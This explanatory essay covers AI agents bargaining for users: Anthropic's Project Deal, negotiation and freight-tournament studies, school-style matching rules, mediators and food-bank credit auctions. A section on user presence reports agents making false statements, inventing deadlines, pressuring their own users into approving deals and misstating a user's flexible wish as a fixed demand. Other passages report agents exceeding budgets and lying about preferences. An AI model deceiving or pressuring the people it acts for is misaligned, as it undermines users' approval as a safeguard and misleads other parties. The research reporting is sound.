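Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people in each. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not learn which until they had answered a survey about all four.

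In the real market, more than 500 items were listed, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then met to hand over the goods, including a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned. Afterward, 46% of participants told Anthropic they would pay for such a service.

The mixed markets showed what the better model was worth.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
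|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The price differences are small in dollars, but the median item cost only $12.

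### What the price estimates mean

People sold very different things, so a comparison of average prices would partly reflect who happened to own a snowboard. Anthropic's regression compares the same item across markets instead. It treats each price as a sum:

price = the item's usual price + an adjustment for the market + $2.68 if the seller has Opus − $2.45 if the buyer has Opus + chance

For example, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. The regression averages many such comparisons across the 161 items that sold at least twice. A simpler comparison of the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other found that Opus got $3.64 more on average.

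Suppose a lamp would sell for $20 if both sides had Haiku. The regression then predicts these prices:

| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has Haiku | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| Seller has Opus | $22.68 | $20.23 |

The buyer pays $2.68 more if only the seller upgrades to a better agent, but the price ends up almost where it started if both upgrade. So a better agent helps its user on price mainly when the other side doesn't have one.

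The extra deals may be a different matter, because a sale can benefit both sides. The blogger dgallitelli, who went through the experiment's technical appendix, reports 115, 93, 104 and 52 deals for the four pairings of buyer and seller models. These 364 deals must come from the two mixed markets, since the real market alone had more than 115 deals between Opus agents. All four markets had 782 deals in total, which leaves 418 for the two all-Opus markets. Those two averaged 209 deals, compared with 182 in the mixed markets. So Opus probably found some trades that would not otherwise have happened, and did not just take them from Haiku users. But the real market had only 186 deals, so nearly all of the difference comes from the other all-Opus run.

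The regression has other weaknesses. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, that would appear in the regression as bargaining skill, and Anthropic acknowledges that this might overstate the effect. dgallitelli adds that Anthropic analysed its own experiment, did not register its plan in advance and has not released the data.

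The participants were also colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One asked his agent to be nice and not haggle, because he would be trading with coworkers. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the dollar amounts are unlikely to carry over to today's agents. The gap between a free agent and an expensive one may now be larger or smaller than the one between Haiku and Opus was.

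### Why Haiku users didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Averages near the midpoint of 4 are weaker evidence that participants were content than they seem, because ratings at opposite ends of the scale can cancel out.

The survey also asked people to rank the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so a survey this small could easily have missed a modest preference.

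Still, these people saw all four results side by side, while an ordinary user sees only one. In one market Haiku sold a lab-grown ruby for $35, and the owner would have had no reason to suspect that Opus could get $65 for it.

Users also could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard. About 41% of users gave such instructions, according to dgallitelli. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining effect was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who did so paid 56 cents more on average, which was not significant either. However, people chose their own instructions, so this comparison was not randomised, and other research suggests that some instructions matter a great deal.

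### Do other experiments agree?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. Compared with negotiations where both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more and sellers with a weaker model got 7% to 14% less. The better model also helped in Project Deal, but it helped buyers and sellers about equally.

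These percentages are shares of the price, so a seller would lose a larger share of profit. They come from only 39 negotiations that every pairing of models completed. The average price in those negotiations was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive property must dominate the percentages.

Weak agents also failed their users in ways that had little to do with the other side's skill. The worst model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the buyer's budget about 12% of the time, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to $900. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked, then paid more than the list price. These models are now old, but cheap agents may keep making such mistakes after the best ones have stopped.

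A stronger model does not always get the larger share, however. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest tier never did. But the division of gains depended more on which company made the model than on its tier. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When Alibaba's strongest model sold to the other companies' models, it kept only 27%. Project Deal could not have detected these differences between companies because it compared two models from the same one.

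How patient each agent was told to be, which both sides knew, had the biggest influence on the division and explained 90% of the variation that the design produced. Bargaining theory predicts something similar, because a side that loses little by waiting can refuse a poor offer. A company can tell its agent to act more patient than the company is, but a person who is losing her sight has good reason not to risk a delay.

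### A tournament under scarcity

None of these experiments had several agents compete for too few partners. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated freight market. All four researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated negotiation software for freight, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But they published their code and data, and report serious faults in their own programs.

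Nine purpose-built programs acted for shippers, who had goods to move, and nine for carriers, who had trucks. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time. A matching rule then ranked the deals by price and paired shippers with carriers, so a carrier could agree on a price with a shipper and still lose the load to a cheaper rival. The researchers removed two programs from one side to create scarcity.

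When shippers and carriers were equal in number, eight of the 36 comparisons between shippers' programs showed a significant difference in profit. In all eight, one badly trained program lost to another program, and the other programs did not differ significantly from each other. When carriers were scarce, none of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference. Because only one program's results account for the change, it is weak evidence that skill stops mattering when competition is fierce. The badly trained program did better under scarcity, probably because it offered high prices from the start. It got a carrier 81% of the time, while its rivals got one 63% to 71% of the time.

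Carriers' programs differed much more when shippers were scarce, with 30 of 36 comparisons significant. One program that had learned to bargain without rivals got a load 62% of the time in the balanced market, but only 16% of the time when it had to compete for shippers. Its few deals were so profitable that it still earned an average of $41 per negotiation, about the same as the $36 earned by a program that got a load 92% of the time. A freight company might not mind which of the two it used, but somebody who needs one appointment would be far worse off with a 16% chance than a 92% chance, even at a better price.

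The researchers also entered nine language models. These lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never beat them. That result suits a company selling specialised software. All nine models were fairly small and ran on a single workstation, and one got almost no deals because it kept exceeding a 90-second time limit. The leading companies' current models might do much better.

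### When the user is present

Nobody in Project Deal could step in while the agents were bargaining. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what changes when a user can. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, ranging from splitting $100 to selling a bicycle. In the main comparison, one side's agent could consult its user, played by a language model, before and during the negotiation, and the user had to approve the deal. The other side's agent had only written instructions.

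Pan and colleagues also counted what they call misaligned behaviour, such as false statements, invented deadlines and promises about things outside the negotiation.

| User's involvement | Change in payout | Misaligned towards the user | Misaligned towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | – | 2.6% |
| Only replies such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Guidance at the start, then passive | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
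| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The payout rose most in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, by 36% in haggling over a single good and by 26% in splitting $100. It did not change significantly in two games where both sides could gain by trading things they valued differently. An attentive user therefore seems to help an agent more in taking a larger share than in finding better trades. If agents had to bargain for appointments, patients with more free time to attend to their agents would again have an advantage, even over patients using the same model.

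The misaligned behaviour did not raise payouts. Some of its increase when a user is present is unavoidable, since an agent can't mislead a user who isn't there. But the behaviour weakens a common safeguard, the user's approval of the final deal. In one game an agent pushed its user to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its games, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%.

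Agents with a user present were also more likely to describe a flexible wish as a fixed demand. The rate rose from about 3% to 17%. One user explained that a target was not a hard minimum, but the agent then told the other side it was non-negotiable. Suppose Ana would prefer Thursday but could come on any day. If her agent tells the clinic that she can only come on Thursday, she may displace a patient who has no other free day. In a related case from Project Deal, an agent invented a story about moving house while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. The story did no harm there, but an invented story in a message to a clinic might.

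Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for a client while respecting the other side, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Colliander (2026) in *AI ska förhandla din lön*. The results from Pan and colleagues suggest that companies should test any such rule with users in the conversation, since the same model may behave better when no user is present. However, Pan and colleagues simulated the users, and each game had only two sides, so nobody knows how agents would behave with an anxious patient watching and ten rivals competing for the same slot.

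### Telling users which agent they have

Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the study by Zhu and colleagues, told Stanford HAI that companies should be more open about their use of AI, possibly under a policy requirement. If Haiku users had known which model they had, they could have objected or paid for a better one. Someone who sold three items and bought three would have gained about $15 by switching to Opus, according to the regression estimates.

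But if everybody paid for the switch, the price gains would nearly cancel out. Users would gain only any extra trades Opus found, and the provider would keep the fees. When people compete for a single appointment, there are no extra trades to find, so disclosure alone could encourage wasteful spending on better agents.

A model's name also means little to most people. A useful label would show the model's results on similar tasks, with separate figures for buying and selling, since Liang and Xu found that a strong model can be weak in one role. The label should go to the user and not to the other side's agent, which might use it to find easy targets.

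*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a proposal in which agents carry credentials and deal only with agents of similar ability, which would require some disclosure to the other side. This could work in a large marketplace, where a weak agent can find other weak agents to trade with, but not for the clinic's last appointment, because Ana can't choose her rivals.

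### A minimum standard or a common agent

The same paper mentions baseline services, which would guarantee everyone an agent of some minimum quality. The strongest argument for a minimum is that it could prevent the worst failures. A marketplace could refuse agents that often exceed budgets in tests, and automatically check each contract for a loss before it becomes final. Both measures would protect users whether or not the other side had a better agent.

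A minimum standard for agents does less when people compete for the same thing. Suppose ten patients want an appointment and the clinic gives it to the one whose agent argues best. Improving the nine weaker agents won't change the outcome if the tenth is still the best. It would change the outcome if the clinic decided on medical facts and the weaker agents had been failing to report them. A minimum standard for agents that deal with whoever allocates a resource should therefore cover finding and reporting the relevant facts, but needn't cover persuasion.

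Giving everyone the same agent removes differences between models, but not between roles or users. In the experiments by Liang and Xu, identical agents often divided the gains unequally between buyer and seller. That is less of a concern for two patients, who have the same role, but they would still differ in how well they explain what they need and how much time they can spend with the agent. Liang and Xu cite a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which everyone had the same model and the results still varied substantially depending on who wrote the instructions.

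People would also be unable to switch to a better agent, so the company that supplied the common one would have less reason to improve it. For second-hand goods, equality isn't worth that loss. A common agent is easier to justify in a hospital, where patients can't shop around.

### Taking bargaining out of the allocation

For scarce things that people need, a rule that leaves agents nothing to bargain over is safer. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let an agent reach a service, pay for it and prove its identity. None yet specifies who gets a resource when many agents want it. An allocator could use the clinic's random picking order, match people from ranked lists, or give everyone equal credits to bid with.

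Such a rule has to rely on things an agent can't improve by negotiating, like a laboratory result or a lottery number. Adding a rule after the bargaining isn't enough. The freight tournament had a respectable matching rule, but it ranked deals by prices the programs had negotiated, so bargaining still determined who got a truck.

Allocating by rules misses some trades that bargaining finds. No allocator would have guessed that one of Anthropic's employees had 19 ping-pong balls to sell and that another employee's agent would want them. A buyer who dislikes the price can also usually walk away, so a market for household goods should probably keep bargaining, with a minimum standard for agents and honest labels. A patient with failing eyesight can't walk away so easily, and bargaining favours people who can wait, which is roughly the opposite of what a clinic should do.

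Agents could still negotiate after the clinic has assigned its slots. If Ana gets Friday and Ben gets Monday, but each prefers the other's day, their agents can ask the clinic to approve a swap. The swap should involve no money, and neither person needs a particularly good agent to arrange it.

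## Matching rules compared with free negotiation among AI agents

Economists have developed several rules that use ranked lists to match people to places, mainly pupils to schools and junior doctors to hospitals. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested five of these rules on AI agents and compared the results with those the agents reached by negotiating freely.

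### Three patients and three clinics

Suppose three clinics, Central, North and South, each have one neurology appointment. Ana, Ben and Carla rank the clinics, and each clinic has a priority order for the patients, based on something like urgency or where they live.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's wishes | Central | North | South |
| Ben's wishes | North | Central | South |
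| Carla's wishes | Central | North | South |
| Central's priorities | Ben | Carla | Ana |
| North's priorities | Ana | Ben | Carla |

South's priorities don't matter here, because all three patients like it least.

Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, patients apply to clinics in order of preference. Each clinic provisionally accepts its highest-priority applicant and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice.

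| Round | Applications | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Carla to Central, Ben to North | Central holds Carla and rejects Ana; North holds Ben |
| 2 | Ana to North | North holds Ana and rejects Ben |
| 3 | Ben to Central | Central holds Ben and rejects Carla |
| 4 | Carla to North | North keeps Ana and rejects Carla |
| 5 | Carla to South | South holds Carla, and all three places become final |

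The Boston rule, named after the city whose public schools used it until 2005, makes every acceptance final immediately. It fills places from people's first choices, then fills any remaining places from their second choices. Central therefore takes Carla and North takes Ben in the first round. Ana has the highest priority at North, her second choice, but North is full after the first round, so she ends up at South. If her agent had falsely ranked North first, North would have taken her instead of Ben.

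| Rule | Ana gets | Ben gets | Carla gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, honest lists | North | Central | South |
| Boston, honest lists | South | North | Central |
| Boston, Ana's agent puts North first | North | South | Central |

Ana's agent has no such reason to lie under deferred acceptance. She loses nothing by trying Central first, because she can still displace Ben at North afterwards. If the agent puts North first, she still gets North, and if it puts South above North, she gets South. Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for whichever side applies, whatever the preferences are.

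A result is stable if everyone prefers their place to having none, and no patient and clinic would both rather have each other than what they got. Boston's result with honest lists is unstable. Ana prefers North to South and North ranks her above Ben, so Ana and North have a reason to make a private arrangement. Deferred acceptance always gives a stable result when the lists are honest.

A result is Pareto efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the example, the result of deferred acceptance is not efficient if only the patients' wishes count, because Ana and Ben could trade places and both get their first choice while Carla stayed at South. But Central ranks Carla above Ana, so the trade would make the result unstable. No result in this example is both stable and efficient.

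A rule called top trading cycles finds the trade. Each patient points to their favourite clinic, and each clinic points to its highest-priority patient. Ana points to Central, Central to Ben, Ben to North and North to Ana, forming a loop. Everyone in the loop gets the clinic they pointed to, and the process repeats with whoever is left. Random serial dictatorship, in which patients pick in a random order, is also efficient once the order is known, but it ignores the clinics' priorities, and none of the six possible orders gives the stable result here.

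Both rules are strategyproof, so an allocator that wants honest lists still has to choose between stability and efficiency. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), deferred acceptance is the only stable rule that is strategyproof for the applicants.

The choice should depend on what the priorities mean. If Central ranks Carla above Ana because Carla is sicker, Carla can fairly object when Ana gets the place. Her objection is weaker if the ranking reflects only where people live. In either case, refusing the trade would leave Ana and Ben worse off without helping Carla. A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) therefore finds people like Carla, who held Central for two rounds, caused Ana's rejection and then lost the place anyway. It removes Central from Carla's list and starts again, which here gives the same result as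 top trading cycles. EADA is more efficient than deferred acceptance but, unlike it, is not strategyproof. Hoshino and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of pupils in New York City could have had a school they preferred to the one deferred acceptance gave them.

### Skilled and honest families in Boston

Boston used its old rule to assign more than 75,000 pupils between 1999 and 2005. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) suggest that the rule is popular because it gives as many people as possible the first choice they reported. This count can overstate how many people get what they want, because agents can lie about preferences. After Ana's agent lies, two of the three patients get the clinic they listed first, but only Carla gets the one she most wanted.

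Some parents understood the rule well. One group of about 180 advised members to make their first choice a less popular school they liked, or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second. Nearly 20% of pupils instead listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 27% of those pupils got no school on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found that many unassigned pupils could have got one of their listed schools with a different strategy.

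Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, model a city where some families always report their preferences honestly and others submit the list that serves them best given everyone else's. They prove that honest pupils in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at every school except their own first choice. Similarly, Ben has the highest priority at Central but honestly ranks it second, and Carla already has the seat when his second choice is considered.

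They also prove that every skilled pupil does at least as well under Boston as under deferred acceptance, provided the skilled families settle on the combination of lists that suits them best. This may explain why the parents' group opposed the change. When an honest family learns to choose its list strategically, it does at least as well as before, while the families who were already skilled do no better.

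Some honest families do better under the Boston rule, though. When only Ana's agent lies, Carla does better than under deferred acceptance, while Ben does worse. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large random markets, many honest pupils prefer the Boston rule and many skilled strategists prefer deferred acceptance. The main objection to the Boston rule is therefore that a family's result depends on how well it guesses what others will do.

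Giving everyone a skilled AI agent would remove the advantage, but the rule would still not be worth keeping. Pathak and Sönmez cite an earlier proof that the rule leads to stable results if every family is skilled. In the example, Ben's agent could respond to Ana's agent by putting Central first. All three patients would then get what deferred acceptance would have given them, but only if the agents guessed correctly about each other.

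### How AI agents did under each rule

Hoshino and colleagues set up small markets in which five agents applied for places and five agents offered one place each. Every agent knew everyone's preferences and priorities. The researchers used two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and five sets of preferences, and described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries. They ran each combination of model, preferences and market description 100 times under each of the five rules and two forms of negotiation, for a total of 21,000 trials.

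Under a matching rule, each applicant's agent submitted one ranked list, and a program then made the matches. In negotiation, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, and an applicant's agent could formally apply at any time. In one form of negotiation, a program paired the agents at random each round, and in the other, the applicants' agents chose whom to approach.

| | Stable results | Efficient results |
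|---|---|---|
| Negotiation with random partners | At most 60% in any setting | At most 46% in any setting |
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% in every setting | Depends on the preferences |
| Random serial dictatorship | Depends on the preferences | At least 99% in every setting |

The differences are large partly because the agents had much less to do under the rules. Random serial dictatorship is efficient whenever the lists are honest, so its 99% mainly measures honesty. The negotiating agents were also at a disadvantage because acceptances were final, as under the Boston rule. An employer that took a reasonable applicant in round one couldn't switch to a better one in round two. Agents that could make provisional deals might have done better.

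Negotiation worked better when applicants' agents chose whom to approach. Most settings still fell below 70% on both stability and efficiency, but in three settings 99% or 100% of results were stable. With one set of preferences, GPT-5.2's negotiations were efficient in 84% to 93% of trials, sometimes beating top trading cycles.

These successes came in the easiest markets, which used two sets of preferences. In one, all five applicants had different first choices. In the other, three applicants wanted the same place, but the two who missed out had second choices that nobody else was seeking. Agents can apparently settle who gets what when applicants mostly want different things, but that is weak evidence of what they would do when ten patients want the same appointment.

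The agents were more honest than people had been in earlier experiments.

| Rule | Honest lists, AI agents | Honest lists, people |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | 87% | About 70% |

The figures for deferred acceptance and EADA come from the two sets of preferences in which participants could gain by lying under EADA. People were nevertheless more honest under EADA, while the AI agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, as theory would predict. The comparison for random serial dictatorship is less exact because people had received different instructions.

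The paper's appendix prints the same explanation for deferred acceptance as for EADA. This is probably a copying mistake, since the agents behaved differently under the two rules. If the agents did receive the same explanation for both rules, the honesty figure for deferred acceptance would mean little.

Under the Boston rule, the agents lied far more often, and those that did usually got a better match. If a manipulable rule works now because most people don't study it, the allocator should expect problems once those people have agents.

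The agents behaved most oddly under top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule, meaning that no lie can help an applicant. Gemini's honesty rate was still mostly between 70% and 90%, and in some of the job markets, fewer than half of the results were efficient. A lie may well hurt the person the agent represents, and Ana would probably never find out that her agent had lost her a better appointment. Hoshino and colleagues think the agents either misunderstood the procedure or reasoned too cleverly about it, but could not tell which. GPT-5.2 ran with its built-in reasoning turned off, so a model with reasoning turned on might make fewer such mistakes.

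The wording of the scenario also affected efficiency. With identical preferences, an average of about 60% of results were efficient in the job markets and 67% in the school and nursery markets. Perhaps the models associate job hunting with strategy.

A clinic that uses a strategyproof rule can tell the agents in its instructions that honesty is their best strategy. The researchers deliberately withheld this information to see whether the agents would work it out. A clinic could also choose random serial dictatorship or deferred acceptance over top trading cycles, since those rules give an agent less to misunderstand.

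### What remains untested for medical places

Ana's agent wouldn't know how Ben and Carla rank the clinics. Hoshino and colleagues gave agents full information because it makes lying easiest, so the high honesty under deferred acceptance is a good sign for clinics where agents know less. The negotiation results are harder to apply to the clinics. Real agents negotiate partly to learn things, such as whether Ben could easily come on another day. The agents in the experiment already knew everything that mattered, so negotiation couldn't show this advantage. But with less information, they might also have negotiated even worse.

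The researchers also fixed the priorities in advance, so no agent could lie about the facts that determine them. Some hospitals have told such lies for organ waiting lists, and deferred acceptance wouldn't prevent them. Suppose Carla's agent invents a symptom that moves her above Ben at Central. Even if everyone still ranks the clinics honestly, Carla now keeps her place at Central and Ben drops to South.

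Perhaps the largest gap is that the experiment had five places for five applicants, so it tested only who would get which place. The hardest medical decisions are about who will get none. If only Central had an appointment, deferred acceptance would give it to the applicant with the highest priority. All the difficult questions would then be about how Central sets its priorities, which matching theory doesn't answer.

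Patients also applied all at once, whereas in a real clinic they arrive over time. A provisional place works well when everybody applies in the same week, but badly if Ben has already arranged time off work for an appointment that a later, sicker applicant can take from him.

### Agents that debate how to divide a hospital's resources

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports a more favourable result for discussion between agents. Two agents spent three rounds debating how to divide a hospital's resources among eight invented patients. In the paper's example, the hospital had three intensive care beds, two ventilators, limited amounts of two drugs, 80 nursing hours a week and three surgical slots.

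One agent received documents on an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or John Rawls's view that institutions should do the best they can for the worst off. Its opponent either had no such guidance or had instructions to favour patients based on age, race, wealth and similar traits. The 600 debates used two older open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can produce a fairer allocation than either agent would have proposed alone, but their figures support a weaker claim. The Rawlsian agent's final proposal met 67% of the worst-off patient's needs when its opponent was unguided and 59% when its opponent was biased. The biased agent's own final proposal met 6%. Debating the biased agent therefore made the Rawlsian agent's proposal somewhat less fair, and the two proposals were still so far apart that somebody would have had to choose between them.

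The measure of need also counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so one hour of nursing counts as much as twenty. An allocation can therefore score well by spreading nurses and drugs too thinly to help.

The ethical theory an agent was given also did not reliably predict its behaviour. The agent given utilitarian documents should have scored best on expected survival, but the agent given documents about prioritising disadvantaged people scored higher. A hospital that gave an agent an ethical theory would still have to check how the agent applied it.

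Neither agent represented a patient. They were more like members of a triage committee who disagree about ethics than like Ana's and Ben's agents, which compete for the same appointment on behalf of different people. The debates also covered many resources at once, so an agent could concede nursing hours and hold firm on a bed. Agents competing for a clinic's last appointment can't compromise in this way. The study therefore doesn't contradict the poor results of negotiation in the matching experiment. At most, it suggests that an allocator using AI models to draft a policy might learn something by having them criticise each other.

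### A mediator that agents may refuse to use

All the rules so far assume that people have to accept the allocator's decision. Game theorists also study mediators, which agents can choose to let decide for them. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes one for situations such as restaurant bookings. Each agent submits its choice and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator then looks for the combination of choices that gives its users the greatest total benefit and leaves none of them worse off than their original choices would have.

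Suppose an appointment at Central is worth 10 to both Ana and Ben, and one at North is worth 6. If both ask for Central, each has a 50% chance of getting it and otherwise gets nothing, so each gets 5 on average. If the mediator instead sends one of them to North, that person gets 6 and the other gets 10, both more than the average of 5 from competing.

Now suppose North is full. Anything that raises Ben's chance of getting Central lowers Ana's. A voluntary mediator that promises not to harm its users has to leave their chances as they are, even if Ben is much sicker. It can help users only by finding opportunities they would otherwise waste. An allocator that both must obey, however, can give Ben the Central appointment.

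Older mediator designs get agents to join by punishing those who stay out. In the restaurant example, the mediator would send all its users to the same restaurant as the one person who refused, leaving everyone worse off. In simulations by McAleer and colleagues, far fewer agents joined this kind of mediator in the larger games, and total benefits were lower. Such punishment would be even worse at a clinic, where the mediator would have to deliberately block a patient's appointment.

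A mediator could still cut the cost of competing for appointments. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player does better by cheating. Without help, the models consistently failed to cooperate. Of the four remedies tried, mediators and enforceable contracts worked best. None of the games involved a scarce good, but they are similar in structure to the case where 100 people each buy a £15 agent to compete for ten appointments.

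A mediator could draw lots if all 100 people joined, and race on its users' behalf if anyone stayed out. Anyone who left to buy a fast agent would then pay £15 for the same odds they had in the draw, so everyone would have a reason to stay. The clinic would also avoid the traffic from a race, but the draw still wouldn't give priority to the sickest.

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, use the word "mediator" more broadly, to include a platform that bans certain agents or tools. In one of their examples, two parties choose agents to bargain over a contract, and only one party can use a tool that reports market prices. Banning the tool raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. The payoff of the party without the tool rises from 3.90 to 4.62, but the other party's falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so that party would never have volunteered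 for the ban. They recognise that mediation may leave some people worse off, and suggest requiring in some cases that it leave nobody worse off. For scarce medical care, that requirement would protect people who are already ahead, including those who are ahead because they have better agents.

Being able to leave protects people from a bad mediator. When the mediator in the 2021 simulations was wrong about what its users wanted, they stopped using it, and results fell back to about what they had been without it. Patients don't have this protection from an allocator they must obey, so it should give them reasons for its decisions and a way to appeal.

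How much enforcement an allocator needs also depends on its matching rule. If everyone submits honest lists, deferred acceptance leaves no patient and clinic who would both gain from a private deal. After top trading cycles, Carla's agent and Central would both have a reason to make such a deal, so the clinics would need to agree beforehand to turn these offers down.

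## Bidding with equal credits: food banks and proposals for AI agents

A clinic can see from a ranked list that Ana prefers Monday to Friday, but not how much she would give up to get Monday. An allocator can find that out by giving everyone a budget of credits to bid with. If people can't sell the credits or spend them on anything else, rich people can't outbid poor ones. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States, has used this method since 2005. Its bidders are food bank employees, not AI agents.

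### What headquarters didn't know

Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the new system, explains the change in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Before 2005, Feeding America offered each truckload to whichever food bank had received the least food relative to its need. It measured need by a "Goal Factor", roughly the number of poor people in a food bank's area. The food bank had four to six hours to answer, and it lost its place in the queue whether it accepted or refused.

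The queue worked as Feeding America intended, giving a food bank with 1% more need about 1% more pounds of food. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what food banks handed out, and it knew little about the rest. It offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. It could send milk to a food bank without knowing that its fridges were full. Food banks with many local donors had plenty of fresh produce and wanted cereal or pasta, while those with few donors were short of everything.

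Asking food banks what they wanted would not have been enough. Prendergast (2016) points out in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that every food bank will ask for everything if asking for one load doesn't reduce its chance of getting another. Charging real money would force food banks to choose, but it would favour those that are good at raising funds, and the poorest areas may have the least access to donors.

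### How the bidding works

Feeding America created a currency called shares and gave it out in proportion to the Goal Factor, so budgets are equal per person in need, not per food bank. Food banks submit sealed bids twice each weekday. The highest bidder for each load gets it and pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America returns the shares spent that day to all the food banks, again in proportion to need. If nobody wants a load, food banks can bid less than zero and receive shares for taking it away.

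Suppose two food banks, Hillside and Lakeside, each have 100 shares to bid on a load of cereal and a load of potatoes. Hillside already has too many potatoes. Lakeside is short of everything, and the potatoes would feed more of its clients than the cereal. Each food bank divides its shares between the loads according to how much it values each one.

| | Value of cereal | Value of potatoes | Bid on cereal | Bid on potatoes | Value of half of each load | Value of the load it wins |
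|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 9 | 1 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Lakeside | 4 | 6 | 40 | 60 | 5 | 6 |

Hillside gets the cereal and Lakeside the potatoes, and both do better than if they had split each load equally. Headquarters could have arranged this itself if it had known how much each food bank valued each load. Equal budgets also prevent either food bank from winning both loads, since outbidding the other on both would require more than 100 shares.

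Food banks don't have to bid honestly. Lakeside could have won the potatoes with 11 shares and saved the other 49 for later. But if Lakeside guessed too low, Hillside would get potatoes it hardly wants. Prendergast argued for charging the winner only the second-highest bid, which would have made guessing less important, but the group preferred the simpler rule of charging winners what they bid. Food banks can look up past prices to help them guess.

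### Protecting small food banks

Many food bank directors distrusted markets. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Arnold served on the design committee and later became one of the system's most enthusiastic users. Most of the directors' worries turned out to be about practical details that might favour large food banks, and the committee added a safeguard for each.

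| Worry | Safeguard | Use up to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Large food banks have staff who can bid at the last second | Sealed bids, with food listed at least two hours ahead | Every auction |
| A truckload is too much for a small food bank | Joint bids | 1.2% to 2% of winning bids |
| The best loads cost more than a small food bank has | Interest-free credit, repaid from later shares | About 11% of winning bids from 2008 |
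| Some directors may find bidding intimidating | A Feeding America employee can bid for them | Only during directors' holidays |
| The Goal Factor misses some kinds of need | A committee can raise a food bank's figure by up to 50% | Never |

Prendergast takes the lack of appeals and of delegated bidding as a sign that small food banks were not at a disadvantage. That is plausible for organisations with paid staff who bid every week, but their experience is little evidence of whether a sick person could manage without help.

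### What changed

A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, which showed how wrong it had been to treat all pounds of food alike. Food banks with good local donors bought smaller amounts of expensive food and left some of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Food banks that concentrated on cheaper food received 66% more of it than under the old system, and 10% more of the expensive food.

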